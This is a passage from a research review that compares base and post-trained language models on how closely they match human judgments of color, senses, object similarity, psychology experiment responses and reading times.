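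Tuned models may still have understood the question or the notation better. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 named colors less well when they replaced hex codes with coordinates from two other color systems, although its similarity ratings stayed about as good. If tuning helps a model interpret three decimal numbers as a color, its naming will improve even if it already had the color categories before tuning.

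The pattern had exceptions. The tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B, one of the largest models in the set, agreed poorly with English color categories. The categories produced by the tuned Olmo 2 32B and a small tuned Qwen model resembled those of little-documented languages in the World Color Survey more than those of English. Imel and Zaslavsky also followed Olmo 2 32B through its training and found that agreement with English rose only slightly during pretraining. This suggests that most of that model's improvement came from post-training, though it does not show that preference tuning in particular was responsible.

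Google's proprietary Gemini 2.0 and the tuned version of its open-weight Gemma 3 27B had some of the best results, both coming close to the English system. The researchers tested no other proprietary family, and they had Gemini generate its answers instead of reading its probabilities, so the results aren't enough to rank proprietary and open-weight models in general.

To check whether models were only repeating English usage, Imel and Zaslavsky also gave them invented words randomly assigned to colors. A model saw some of these pairs and labeled every color chip, and a sample of its labels became the examples for the next round. Over many rounds the categories became more orderly and more like those of human languages, as they do when people perform the same task. Only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the full range of simple and elaborate systems that people arrive at, while the other models drifted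 toward simple ones.

As of December 2026, color naming appears to be the only one of these sensory tasks that researchers have given to both base and tuned versions of text models. No such comparison seems to exist for similarity ratings of pitch, loudness, consonants, taste or timbre, nor for smell or touch. Color naming also depends on a language's conventions, so a better naming score doesn't necessarily mean better judgments of how alike two colors look.

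### Matching colors without their labels

Two sets of similarity ratings can correlate well and still differ greatly in detail. Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues used a stricter test on 93 colors in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023). They had similarity ratings from 426 people with typical color vision and 257 with red-green color blindness, and collected ratings of every pair from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with the colors given as hex codes.

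The test removes the labels from both sets of colors and tries to recover them from the pattern of distances alone. If $D_{ij}$ is the human distance between colors $i$ and $j$, and $D'_{kl}$ is the model's distance between colors $k$ and $l$, the method looks for a matching $\Gamma$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{i,j,k,l}\left(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\right)^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}.$$

Here $\Gamma_{ik}$ is the weight of the match between human color $i$ and model color $k$. A good matching pairs colors that have similar distances to all the others. The researchers ran the search 500 times and kept the solution with the smallest mismatch. They then restored the labels and counted how many human colors were matched to the same color in the model. Guessing would match one color in 93 correctly.

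They ran the same test on two standard color systems, RGB and LAB, as a baseline. RGB describes a color by its red, green and blue content, while LAB is designed so that distances between colors roughly match the differences people perceive.

| Comparison | Rank correlation | Colors matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Typical vision and GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| Typical vision and LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
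| Typical vision and GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| Typical vision and RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Typical vision and color-blind | 0.57 | 7.5% |
| Color-blind and GPT-4 | 0.67 | 1.1% |

GPT-4's correlation with people is only a little higher than that of LAB, a fixed formula with no language training, but GPT-4 matched 85 colors and LAB matched four. GPT-4's ratings must therefore contain detail about human color similarity that distance in LAB does not. GPT-3.5 matched 11 colors, but many of its errors matched a color to a neighboring one. The number of matches therefore exaggerates the difference between the two models, because a near miss counts the same as a match on the opposite side of the color wheel.

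GPT-4's ratings correlated fairly well with those of color-blind participants, but the matching failed almost completely. Color-blind participants could hardly be matched with participants with typical color vision either. It therefore matters whose judgments serve as the standard. Someone using GPT-4 to predict how a color scheme looks to people would mostly get the view of those with typical vision. Both GPT models were again tuned chat models, with no base version for comparison.

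### How strongly words evoke each sense

Psychologists also ask people how strongly they experience a word's meaning through each sense. "Coffee", for example, gets high ratings for smell and taste. In these perceptual strength ratings, people judge words rather than a color or sound they are perceiving, so the task may be more natural for a text model.

*Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* covers 3,611 English words from the Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms, a large collection of perceptual strength ratings. Four OpenAI models received the same instructions as the human raters, with no examples, and rated each word ten times from 0 to 5 on the five usual senses and interoception, the sense of the body's internal state. The table gives rank correlations with the human averages. Its last column gives the average correlation between two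 groups of ten people.

| Sense | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Human groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Taste | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Touch | −0.10 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Interoception | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Smell | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Vision | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.70 |

GPT-4 and GPT-4o match the level of agreement between two groups of ten people on taste and smell, but that agreement is only moderate. For taste, the Spearman–Brown correction gives a reliability of 0.64, which puts the ceiling on a model's correlation with the human ratings at about 0.80, far above either model's score. The correction is approximate because it assumes ordinary rather than rank correlations.

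The newer GPT-4o's ratings were further from human ratings overall than GPT-4's, with the largest shortfall in vision. This is surprising because GPT-4o could handle audio and video as well as text and images. The researchers also compared the whole profile of ratings for each word. They counted a model's profile as accurate unless it was further from the human average than 95% of comparisons between two human groups. GPT-4 was accurate on 83% of words, GPT-4o on 74% and GPT-3.5 on 23%.

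A model's ratings can also closely match the human pattern across senses while being higher than people's overall. GPT-4o rated "teatime" 4.4 for taste and 3.8 for smell, while people rated it 2.67 and 1.81. The distance between the two profiles is only 0.032, where 0 means identical, because the study's measure compares the balance between senses and ignores their overall level. All four models rated most senses higher than people did. GPT-3.5's average rating for touch was 3.97, compared with 1.21 for people.

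The researchers left out open-weight models because they thought weak general language ability would make a poor score hard to interpret. The results therefore can't show whether proprietary models do better than open-weight ones, and they include no base model. In *Evaluating sensorimotor knowledge in large language models*, Hollander also gave models the original instructions for the Lancaster norms but reached the less favorable conclusion that they struggle with this kind of sensory knowledge.

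Training directly on human ratings can greatly improve the scores. In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) applied SFT to GPT-4o-mini with ratings on 11 dimensions, covering the six senses and actions with parts of the body. The correlation between the model's and people's similarity structures for 1,572 English concepts rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English score to 0.58, so the model had learned more than the ratings of particular English words.

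The gain depended heavily on the form of the training. A version trained on sensory information in question-and-answer form improved only slightly at giving ratings, and on 5 of the 11 dimensions it did no better than the original. OpenAI had already post-trained GPT-4o-mini, which Wu and colleagues call their base model, so their experiment measures the effect of extra training on the task itself. Since even training on sensory questions and answers did little to improve the model's ratings, ordinary preference data seems unlikely to improve them much.

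### Smell and touch

Smells have no equivalent of a color's hex code, and most people have few words for them. In *Sniff AI*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had 40 people sniff scents from a set of 20 and describe them aloud. Software transcribed each description, and an OpenAI embedding model turned it into a list of 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning. The system then guessed the scent whose description had the most similar numbers. In a second task, participants described how an unknown scent differed from a known one, and the system added this difference to the known scent's numbers to find the unknown one.

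Agreement was limited. The system favored lemon and peppermint and repeatedly failed to recognize rosemary. When one participant described a fresh, green plant used in stews or with chicken, it guessed eucalyptus. But it correctly matched an "intense masculine scent" to oakmoss.

The reference descriptions may explain part of the difficulty. The one for rosemary included the plant's Latin name, the essential oil as the source of the scent and a chemical registry number, but nothing about how rosemary smells or its use in cooking. An embedding model also doesn't answer questions as a chat assistant does, so these results are little evidence of how well a tuned assistant could name the scent if asked.

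Zhong and colleagues describe similar problems with touch. In an earlier study, they used an embedding model to identify textiles from people's descriptions of handling them, and again found limited agreement and a bias toward certain materials. In another study, six models that accept images described how textiles feel, and their descriptions differed from people's in tone and wording.

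## Judging which objects are alike before and after post-training

Studdiford and colleagues made the broadest comparison of base and tuned models on a similarity task. They asked 77 open-weight models which of two everyday objects was more like a third, then compared the answers with human judgments of the same objects. Tuned models matched the human judgments much better than base models did, but base models may have scored poorly partly because they answered in the wrong format.

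### Triplet tasks and the human data

A triplet task presents three items at a time. In the odd-one-out version, a participant picks the item least like the other two. In the anchored version, one item is the reference and the participant picks which of the other two is more like it. Neither version needs a rating scale, which is an advantage because people use scales differently, as Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cat, Rat, Meow*.

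The human data come from THINGS, a collection of images covering 1,854 kinds of object. Online participants saw three object images on each trial and chose the odd one out, according to *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026). The full set has about 4.7 million judgments from 12,340 people. These cover less than half a percent of the roughly one billion possible triplets, so the THINGS researchers used them to fit a map that also predicts judgments for the rest.

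The map gives each object $i$ a list of non-negative numbers $x_i$, and the similarity of two objects is $s_{ij} = x_i \cdot x_j$. The probability that a person treats $i$ and $j$ as the similar pair, leaving $k$ as the odd one out, is

$$P(i,j \mid i,j,k) = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}} + e^{s_{ik}} + e^{s_{jk}}}.$$

Suppose a lion and an owl have a similarity of 2, and each has a similarity of 0 with a banjo. The map then predicts that about 79% of people will pick the banjo. The fitting procedure also pushes most of the numbers toward zero, which makes each dimension easier to interpret as a property such as being an animal or being food.

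### Results for 77 models

Studdiford and colleagues selected 128 of the objects, including both living and artificial things that varied in familiarity and size. Each model answered 35,000 anchored questions, such as whether a lion is more similar to an owl or a banjo, and was told to reply only with the item's name. Theory suggests that a reliable 30-dimensional map of 128 objects needs about 128 × 30 × log₂(128) ≈ 26,900 judgments, so 35,000 left a margin. An algorithm then mapped the objects, placing them close together if the model often chose them as similar. The alignment score was the Procrustes $R^2$ between this map and the human one.

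Instruction-tuned models scored significantly higher than the others (t = 5.11, p < 0.001). Their maps also had tighter clusters, with animals closer to other animals and foods closer to other foods. The instruction-tuned group includes models such as Google's Flan-T5, which had supervised training on instructions but no preference tuning.

The group comparison mixes models from different developers, but the full ranking also allows base models to be compared with their own tuned versions. Excluding the older T5 models, there are 18 such pairs. The tuned version scored higher in 15 of them, and the average gain across all 18 was 0.14. The table shows half of the pairs, including one of the three exceptions.

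| Model | Base $R^2$ | Tuned $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.294 | 0.446 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.104 | 0.459 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.363 | 0.492 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.178 | 0.440 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.369 | 0.433 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.143 | 0.460 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.299 | 0.414 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.122 | 0.160 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.175 | 0.103 |

To separate the effect of tuning from other differences between models, Studdiford and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted alignment from all the recorded model properties and allowed each model family its own average. Tuning was the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.13 (standard error 0.024), close to the average gain in the matched pairs.

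Wider networks, which represent each token with more numbers, also did better, with coefficients of 0.049 for the width of the feed-forward layers and 0.048 for the width of the main representation. Models that accept longer inputs did better too (0.042), although the questions were only a sentence or two long. Parameter count alone correlated with alignment at 0.45 but explained nothing further once the regression included the other properties.

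Training on images as well as text made no difference in a simple comparison and was associated with slightly lower alignment in the regression (−0.102, standard error 0.052). That estimate is about two standard errors from zero and is based on few models, so it is weak evidence that image training lowers alignment. Still, the two results give some reason to doubt that a model needs images to judge objects as people do.

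The tuning effect held in 10,000 random subsets of 50 models. Studdiford and colleagues also repeated the study with 213 emotion words, such as "dread" and "love". Tuned models again did better, so the advantage is not specific to objects that people can picture.

### Which stage of training helped

Four sets of checkpoints let Studdiford and colleagues follow alignment through post-training. They report that SFT and DPO generally improved it, while RLVR had a more muted effect. These are the scores they give for each stage:

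| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instella 3B | 0.241 | 0.293 | 0.374 | – |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.179 | 0.347 | 0.357 | 0.241 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.299 | 0.392 | 0.406 | 0.414 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.358 | 0.301 | 0.352 | 0.424 |
| Average | 0.269 | 0.333 | 0.372 | 0.360 |

The Llama row appears to contain a labeling error. The stage results list 0.358 for "base" and 0.424 for "RLVR", but in the full ranking 0.358 is the score of Tülu 3 8B, the finished model from the Allen Institute's post-training of Llama, and 0.424 is the score of Meta's assistant version. The full ranking has no base version of Llama 3.1 8B. If the ranking is right, the Tülu scores are 0.301 after SFT, 0.352 after DPO and 0.358 after RLVR, with no base score.

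This correction removes the only case in which SFT seemed to reduce alignment. In the three remaining families with a base score, average alignment rises from 0.240 to 0.344 after SFT and 0.379 after DPO. RLVR then adds less than 0.01 for both OLMo 2 13B and Tülu 3 but lowers OLMo 2 7B's score by 0.116, most of what it had gained. Studdiford and colleagues do not explain that drop.

The SFT step is the largest, but also the hardest to interpret, because it is where a model learns to answer questions. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models through the same stages, handles this by using base models only as a reference. The base models needed worked examples in the prompt, so the main comparisons are between the SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints, which all received the same kind of prompt.

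For the object judgments, the step from SFT to DPO is the best evidence that approach gives about preference tuning. Alignment rose in all four families, by 0.081 for Instella, 0.051 for Tülu 3, 0.014 for OLMo 2 13B and 0.010 for OLMo 2 7B. If DPO had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all four would rise one time in 16. Three of the four families come from the same developer, so they are not fully independent. Preference tuning may well have helped, but the average gain of 0.039 is much smaller than the difference between base and finished models. Some of that gain could also come from DPO making the models better at replying with only an object's name.

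The small RLVR gains are consistent with *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026), which reports that SFT shifts and compresses several of a model's internal concept directions, whereas RLVR largely preserves them. Those concepts concern safety and values, so the finding may not extend to concepts of objects such as lions and banjos. If it does, the drop in OLMo 2 7B more likely reflects a change in how the model answered than a loss of knowledge about objects.

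### Different questions for people and models

People and models did slightly different tasks. People picked the odd one out from three pictures, while models read three words and picked the closer match to an anchor. The two kinds of question provide different information, though Studdiford and colleagues treat them as equivalent. If someone picks the banjo as the odd one out from a lion, an owl and a banjo, it follows that the lion and the owl are each more like the other than like the banjo. But this choice doesn't show whether the banjo is more like the lion or the owl. When the anchor is chosen at random, a third of the anchored questions have the odd one out as their anchor.

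The researchers also used different algorithms for the human and model maps. To check whether this mattered, they applied both algorithms to anchored human judgments of 77 objects, and the resulting maps matched almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.99). This rules out the algorithm as an important source of error. But both of these maps came from the same anchored judgments, so the check does not show that odd-one-out questions would have given the same result.

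The form of the question may matter little for people. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compares maps built from feature lists, triplet judgments and pair ratings. The human maps agreed closely with one another, but the model's did not. The model's triplet answers accounted for 80% of the variance in distances on the human triplet map, whereas its pair ratings accounted for only 14%. A model's map therefore depends partly on what the researcher asked. The two kinds of triplet question are much more alike than triplets and ratings, so any effect of switching between them should be smaller.

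These mismatches probably lower every model's score. They could explain the tuned models' advantage only if they lowered base models' scores more, and no one seems to have tested that by giving base and tuned models both kinds of question.

### Whether base models answered properly

A more serious problem is that badly formatted replies may have lowered the base models' scores. The prompts for these models had no worked examples, only an added "Answer:", and Studdiford and colleagues do not describe in their methods how they handled replies that named neither object.

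The base models' scores suggest that the prompt suited some of them much better than others. The tuned versions of Qwen 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B scored almost the same, at 0.446 and 0.459, but the older base model scored 0.294 and the newer one only 0.104. The base version of Gemma 3 27B scored less than half as high as the base version of Gemma 2 27B, although its tuned version scored slightly higher. It seems more likely that the newer base models responded differently to the prompt than that they knew so much less about everyday objects.

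Alignment also correlated at 0.68 with scores on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark. It correlated more strongly, at 0.74, with scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, so the ability to follow instructions is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Linhardt and colleagues avoided the problem by using the models' internal representations instead of their replies, so a base model could not lose points for bad formatting. They used 2,539 word triplets for which at least 17 people had each judged which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. The researchers fed each word to a model separately and recorded the list of numbers that represented it at each layer. They counted the word whose numbers were more similar to the third word's as the model's choice. The comparison also used the same words and the same kind of question for people and models.

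Tuning usually made little difference on this measure. In nine matched pairs from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OpenELM families, agreement with the human majority rose by an average of only 0.01. Base versions already scored between 0.77 and 0.82, while an individual person agreed with the majority 82% of the time. The exceptions were Qwen 2.5 and Minitron, where tuning added 0.11 to 0.19.

Three of the matched pairs also appear in the 77-model study:

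| Model | $R^2$ from replies, base | $R^2$ from replies, tuned | Internal agreement, base | Internal agreement, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.126 | 0.321 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.178 | 0.440 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.104 | 0.459 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

The two measures use different words and scales, so the sizes of the gains are not directly comparable. But the base Gemma models' replies scored very low, while their internal representations matched people's choices nearly as well as the tuned models' did. For Gemma, much of the apparent benefit of tuning probably comes from better use of knowledge the model already had.

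Qwen's results are harder to interpret because its internal scores also improved. However, Linhardt and colleagues placed each word inside a chat template for tuned models but not for base models. A base model therefore received the word with at most a start marker before it, which may have produced a less typical representation. Some of Qwen's gain could come from this difference in context.

Some tuned models also replied poorly. The tuned Qwen 2.5 0.5B had an internal score of 0.80, but its written answers matched the majority only 44% of the time, although just 4% of its replies were invalid. All four tuned OpenELM models almost never gave a valid answer. When the researchers removed the formatting instructions from the prompt, most tuned models scored close to zero because their replies no longer fitted the scoring rule. Prompt wording affected the tuned models so much that the base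 models' results, which come from one fixed prompt, should be read with caution.

Base models seem to judge similarity somewhat differently from people. Most people said "meow" is closer to "cat" than "rat" is, but every base model's best layer favored "rat". Linhardt and colleagues suggest that people sometimes judge by association when models judge by type, though they had too few examples to be sure. Tuned models made some of the same errors, such as matching "surfboard" with "toothbrush" instead of "pier".

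### Evidence that pretraining supplies the knowledge

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B examples that each paired a description with a word, then had it name a THINGS object from a new description. They used the model's internal representation of that object to predict people's odd-one-out choices. Accuracy rose with more examples and leveled off at 52.4% after 48. Guessing would give 33.3%, and fastText, an older method that assigns each word a fixed list of numbers, reached 43.5%.

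Xu and colleagues think the model learned this structure by predicting text, without experience of the objects. They did not compare the model with its tuned version, so tuning could still improve on 52.4%. But the gain from worked examples means that a base model tested without them, as in the 77-model study, may perform well below its ability.

Work on models' internal representations also suggests that post-training changes how models use knowledge more than the knowledge itself. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) compares base and tuned Llama 3 models on hierarchies such as a panther being a carnivore and a carnivore being a mammal. A simple classifier recovered these relations slightly less accurately from the tuned models, by 0.04 to 0.05. The relations' influence on the next word fell more, by 0.07 to 0.10. Tuning had not made the categories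 any clearer internally, even though Studdiford and colleagues found tighter category clusters in tuned models' answers.

Laubrock found a similar gap between knowledge and answers in the base models that did poorly on negated statements. Even before post-training improved the answers, classifiers could detect almost perfectly from every model's internal state whether a statement was true. The same may have happened with object similarity, where choosing between two named items also requires a model to turn what it represents into a short reply.

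Researchers could test this by giving base models worked examples, or by comparing the probabilities of the two object names instead of using a written answer. Binz and colleagues scored probabilities and found that base models did better, but the models were predicting each person's individual responses rather than a shared map of similarity. As of December 2026, no one appears to have repeated the 77-model comparison with either change.

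The evidence that tuning improves object judgments comes from Studdiford's and Linhardt's teams, which both tested only open-weight models. It gives no reason to expect GPT, Claude or Gemini to agree with people better than a tuned Qwen or Gemma model would.

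## Predicting what individual people answer

Studdiford's team compared models with one map of how people in general group objects. Binz and colleagues tested how well models predict individual participants' responses in psychology experiments. They found the opposite effect, with post-training making predictions worse in almost every comparison, although usually not by much. Results from other studies, on grammar, reading and strategic games, differ on when this loss occurs.

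### Psych-201

Psych-201 is a collection of experiment transcripts that researchers contributed after a public call on social media. It contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session in order, including the instructions, the stimuli and every response. In one transcript, the participant had to press E if a string of letters was an English word and R if it was not. The participant correctly pressed R for "bunkpunk" but wrongly pressed it for "seaplane". A good model of people should assign some probability to mistakes like this.

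Binz and colleagues scored each model by the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of each response, given the session up to that point. They held back 10% of the participants in each dataset, up to 100, for the test set.

In this design, a participant's earlier responses show the model what an answer looks like, so a base model is less likely than in the object study to do badly just because it hasn't learned the format. These responses also show how the participant tends to behave.

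The main comparison covers open-weight models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. The best model overall was the older Qwen2.5-72B, with an average NLL of 1.557, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 21% for the response a person gave. The tasks share no single chance level to compare this with, because some have two options and others, such as word association, have no fixed list of options.

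### The size of the loss

Binz and colleagues report the effect of post-training as Cohen's $d$, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the individual scores:

$$d = \frac{\overline{\mathrm{NLL}}_{\text{post-trained}} - \overline{\mathrm{NLL}}_{\text{base}}}{s}.$$

The measure is calculated for each experiment and then averaged across experiments. A positive value means that the post-trained model predicts people less well. The figures for individual domains come from a heatmap, as described in The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*.

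| Comparison with the base model | Average $d$ |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned models | 0.11 |
| Reasoning models | 0.14 |
| Vision models | 0.07 |
| Qwen2, instruction-tuned | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | 0.04 |
| Qwen3, instruction-tuned | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5, instruction-tuned | 0.16 |
| Economic games | 0.06 |
| Reasoning tasks | 0.12 |
| Psycholinguistics | 0.18 |

By the usual convention, even a $d$ of 0.2 is a small effect. If both models' scores followed bell curves with the same spread, a $d$ of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen score from the base model would be higher than one from the tuned model 53% of the time. For psycholinguistics, the figure would be 55%.

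A small effect can still be consistent. Some responses are much easier to predict than others, and $d$ measures the loss relative to that variation. If the spread $s$ is 1, a $d$ of 0.11 means that where the base model typically gives a person's response a probability of 20%, the tuned model gives it about 18%. A model could be that much worse in every experiment, and the difference would matter little to someone who needs only rough predictions.

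The widening gap between base and instruction-tuned models across Qwen generations is harder to dismiss. Newer base models predict people's answers better than older ones, but instruction tuning now reduces that ability more. Recent base models may also have seen instruction data before post-training begins, which should make the gap look smaller. Something in newer post-training therefore seems to move models further from human behavior. But the comparison uses finished models, so it can't show that preference tuning is the cause.

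Describing the participant in the prompt hardly improved prediction, although such prompts are a popular way to make models answer like particular people. Binz and colleagues put details such as age, gender, nationality and education before the transcript in the form of an interview. The effect on prediction ranged from −0.02 to 0.02.

### Brightness and dots

Psych-201 adds about 110 experiments to its predecessor, Psych-101. Three of the added experiments are in psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. Participants compare brightness in two of them and make judgments about dots in the third.

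The participants saw the stimuli, but the models only read transcripts that describe them in words or numbers. Suppose a person must choose the larger of two groups of 50 and 52 dots. The person will often be wrong because vision is noisy, but a model that reads "50" and "52" can identify the larger group from the numbers. To predict the person's choice, the model needs an estimate of how often people make this mistake, either from its training or from earlier trials. The score therefore measures how well a model predicts human perceptual errors, and a model that post-training has pushed toward correct answers could easily be too confident that the person chose 52.

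Binz and colleagues found a loss from post-training in every domain. The Decoder gives the range as 0.06 to 0.18, so the average for psychophysics should fall within it. That would be a small loss, based on few experiments.

The psycholinguistics tasks are in some ways closer to the object judgments in the previous section, because three of them involve judging similarity between word meanings, between relations, or between words in a way that involves how things look. Yet psycholinguistics had the largest loss from post-training, and tuned models did better in the triplet study. The domain average also includes grammar, word association and text comprehension, so the similarity tasks may not follow it. If they do, the most likely reason for the opposite results is that the two studies score models so differently.

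Binz and colleagues suggest that post-training hurts predictions most in psycholinguistics because base models are trained only to model human language, and post-training gives them another goal. For reasoning tasks, they suggest that base models learn people's shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers overwrites these.

### Sharper answers and chat templates

Sharper answers alone can't explain the loss, because the post-trained models were also less accurate on tasks with a fixed set of choices. A simple form of sharpening raises each probability $q(k)$ to a power and rescales the results to add up to one:

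$$q_T(k) = \frac{q(k)^{1/T}}{\sum_j q(j)^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature $T$ below 1 makes the model more confident but does not change its most probable answer, so some of the tuned models' top answers must have moved away from what people chose.

The accuracy check doesn't show how much of the worsening in NLL comes from these changed answers and how much from overconfidence. Researchers could separate the two by fitting a temperature for each model on other data before scoring it. *HumanDec* (Hou, 2026) did this with models that take images as input, and it reversed one of the results.

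Hou compared two image-reading models with "decision" versions, which developers had trained further to choose among fixed options. The human data came from people who sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as bear or dog. With a fitted temperature, both decision versions predicted people's choices in a separate experiment better than the originals did. Without the fitted temperature, d1-3B still did better than its original, but Intern-Decision-4B did worse than its original, Qwen3.5-4B, in all three comparisons.

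A comparison without this adjustment can therefore make a badly calibrated model look as if it contains less information about people. But Intern-Decision kept its lead even when Hou removed the visual content, so at least some of that lead did not depend on human-like perception of the pictures. Hou's original models may also have already been tuned, and decision training is different from preference tuning.

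Leaving out the chat templates doesn't explain the loss in Psych-201 either, because the tuned models did even worse with the templates. Continuing a transcript may still favor base models, since they are trained to continue documents.

### Training on human responses

Post-training can also make a model more human-like when the model is trained on human behavior. Centaur is a version of Llama that researchers fine-tuned on Psych-101 to predict participants' responses. Binz and colleagues tested it on experiments in Psych-201 that were not in its training data. Its predictions improved by an average $d$ of 0.28, with a standard error of 0.10. This gain is larger than any of the average losses in the table, but it is uncertain, with a range of roughly 0.08 to 0.48 (two standard errors either side).

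The experiments were new to Centaur, but many resembled the gambling, learning and memory tasks in Psych-101. Psych-201 adds more of these tasks in the same transcript format. Centaur may have learned how people behave in such experiments, which is useful but doesn't necessarily help with judging colors or sounds.

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* trains 14 models on the 10.7 million choices in Psych-101. It starts from base models, citing the finding that post-training reduces agreement with human behavior.

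The training method matters as well as the data. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026), ordinary instruction-tuned models wrote longer and less varied responses than people did. Supervised fine-tuning on human responses made the models' writing harder to tell from people's in all four evaluations. Using DPO to favor human responses over model responses had smaller or less consistent effects.

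Such training carried over less well in Hou's image experiments. Hou trained each model once on people's choices, including their mistakes, and once on the correct labels, then repeated this with different training data and random seeds, giving 36 comparisons. On types of distortion left out of training, the models trained on people's choices predicted people better in 31 comparisons, and the other five were inconclusive. But in the separate experiment, the models trained on correct labels did better in 29 comparisons, and the other seven were inconclusive.

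When a person misidentified a picture in that experiment, the models trained on people's choices still chose the same wrong category 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points more often than models without that training. They had learned something general about which mistakes people make, but their probabilities over all trials did not carry over well.

### The GPT-3 result

Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen (2024), in *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like*, reached the opposite conclusion from Binz and colleagues. They tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 davinci (the original, an instruction-tuned version and an RLHF version) on subject–verb agreement, sentence acceptability and knowledge of events. The RLHF version answered most like people, including in its mistakes. It also tended to be less certain where people disagreed more.

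*LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning* (Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen, 2025) gives preliminary results from the same researchers on the agreement task. The models had to continue a phrase such as "The dog with the cats" with "is" or "are". People often make mistakes when a plural noun comes between a singular subject and its verb. Across nine types of sentence, the correlation between model and human accuracy was −0.04 for the original davinci and 0.86 for text-davinci-003, the RLHF model.

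The RLHF model became more human-like by getting worse at grammar. On sentences like the one about the dog and the cats, its accuracy was 28%, compared with 97% for the original model. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues suggest that the training text already contained such errors, and that annotators may have unknowingly favored answers containing them. This would fit the theory that RLHF reweights what a model can already produce, but they did not test this explanation.

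The comparison has two serious weaknesses. With only nine types of sentence, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.86 runs from about 0.46 to 0.97. And text-davinci-003 descends from code-davinci-002, not from the original davinci, so it differs from davinci in pretraining as well as tuning. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues say that RLHF seems to be the main difference, but the model's known ancestry doesn't support treating it as the only one.

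The prompt may also have suited the original model badly. The model did poorly even on sentences such as "The dogs who ate the cakes", where both nouns are plural and neither should lead it to choose the wrong verb. The prompt gave instructions like those for human participants but no examples, and base models struggle most often with prompts of this kind.

Other work on the same generation of models found less human-like behavior. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT whether sentences were grammatical. People answer such questions accurately and consistently, whereas the models were often wrong, changed their answers and tended to say yes. The study included no base model, so it can't show whether tuning caused these problems, but it does show that text-davinci-003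 could make human-like mistakes in one grammar task and quite different ones in another.

### Reading times and brain activity

Reading times provide an older test that doesn't require a model to answer anything. People usually take longer to read unexpected words. Researchers measure how unexpected a word $w_t$ is to a model by its surprisal,

$$h(w_t) = -\log_2 p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

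and check whether it improves a prediction of reading times that already uses word length and frequency. Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, did this for 26 models and two sets of reading data. These are the results for the open-weight pairs, where a higher score means a greater improvement:

| Model | Dundee, base | Dundee, tuned | Natural Stories, base | Natural Stories, tuned |
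|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.33 | 8.97 | 6.41 | 7.07 |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.44 | 9.13 | 5.44 | 5.93 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.21 | 8.67 | 4.51 | 5.60 |
| Falcon 7B | 9.08 | 11.18 | 7.61 | 8.54 |
| Falcon 40B | 8.53 | 9.06 | 5.35 | 5.49 |

The tuned version did better in eight of these ten comparisons, but Kuribayashi and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning often makes models worse at this task. One reason is that they also tested two entropy measures, which describe how uncertain the model's prediction of the next word is. Tuning lowered the score in 13 of 20 comparisons on those measures. Across all three measures, the tuned and base versions each did better in 15 of 30 comparisons.

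Their other reason rests on the known pattern that base models that predict text better tend to predict reading times worse, perhaps because they expect words that would surprise a person. Tuned models predict ordinary text worse than their base versions do, so they should have predicted reading times better. In 32 of 34 cases, they instead predicted reading times worse than base models that were equally good at predicting text. Tuning therefore harmed reading-time prediction more than the direct comparison shows.

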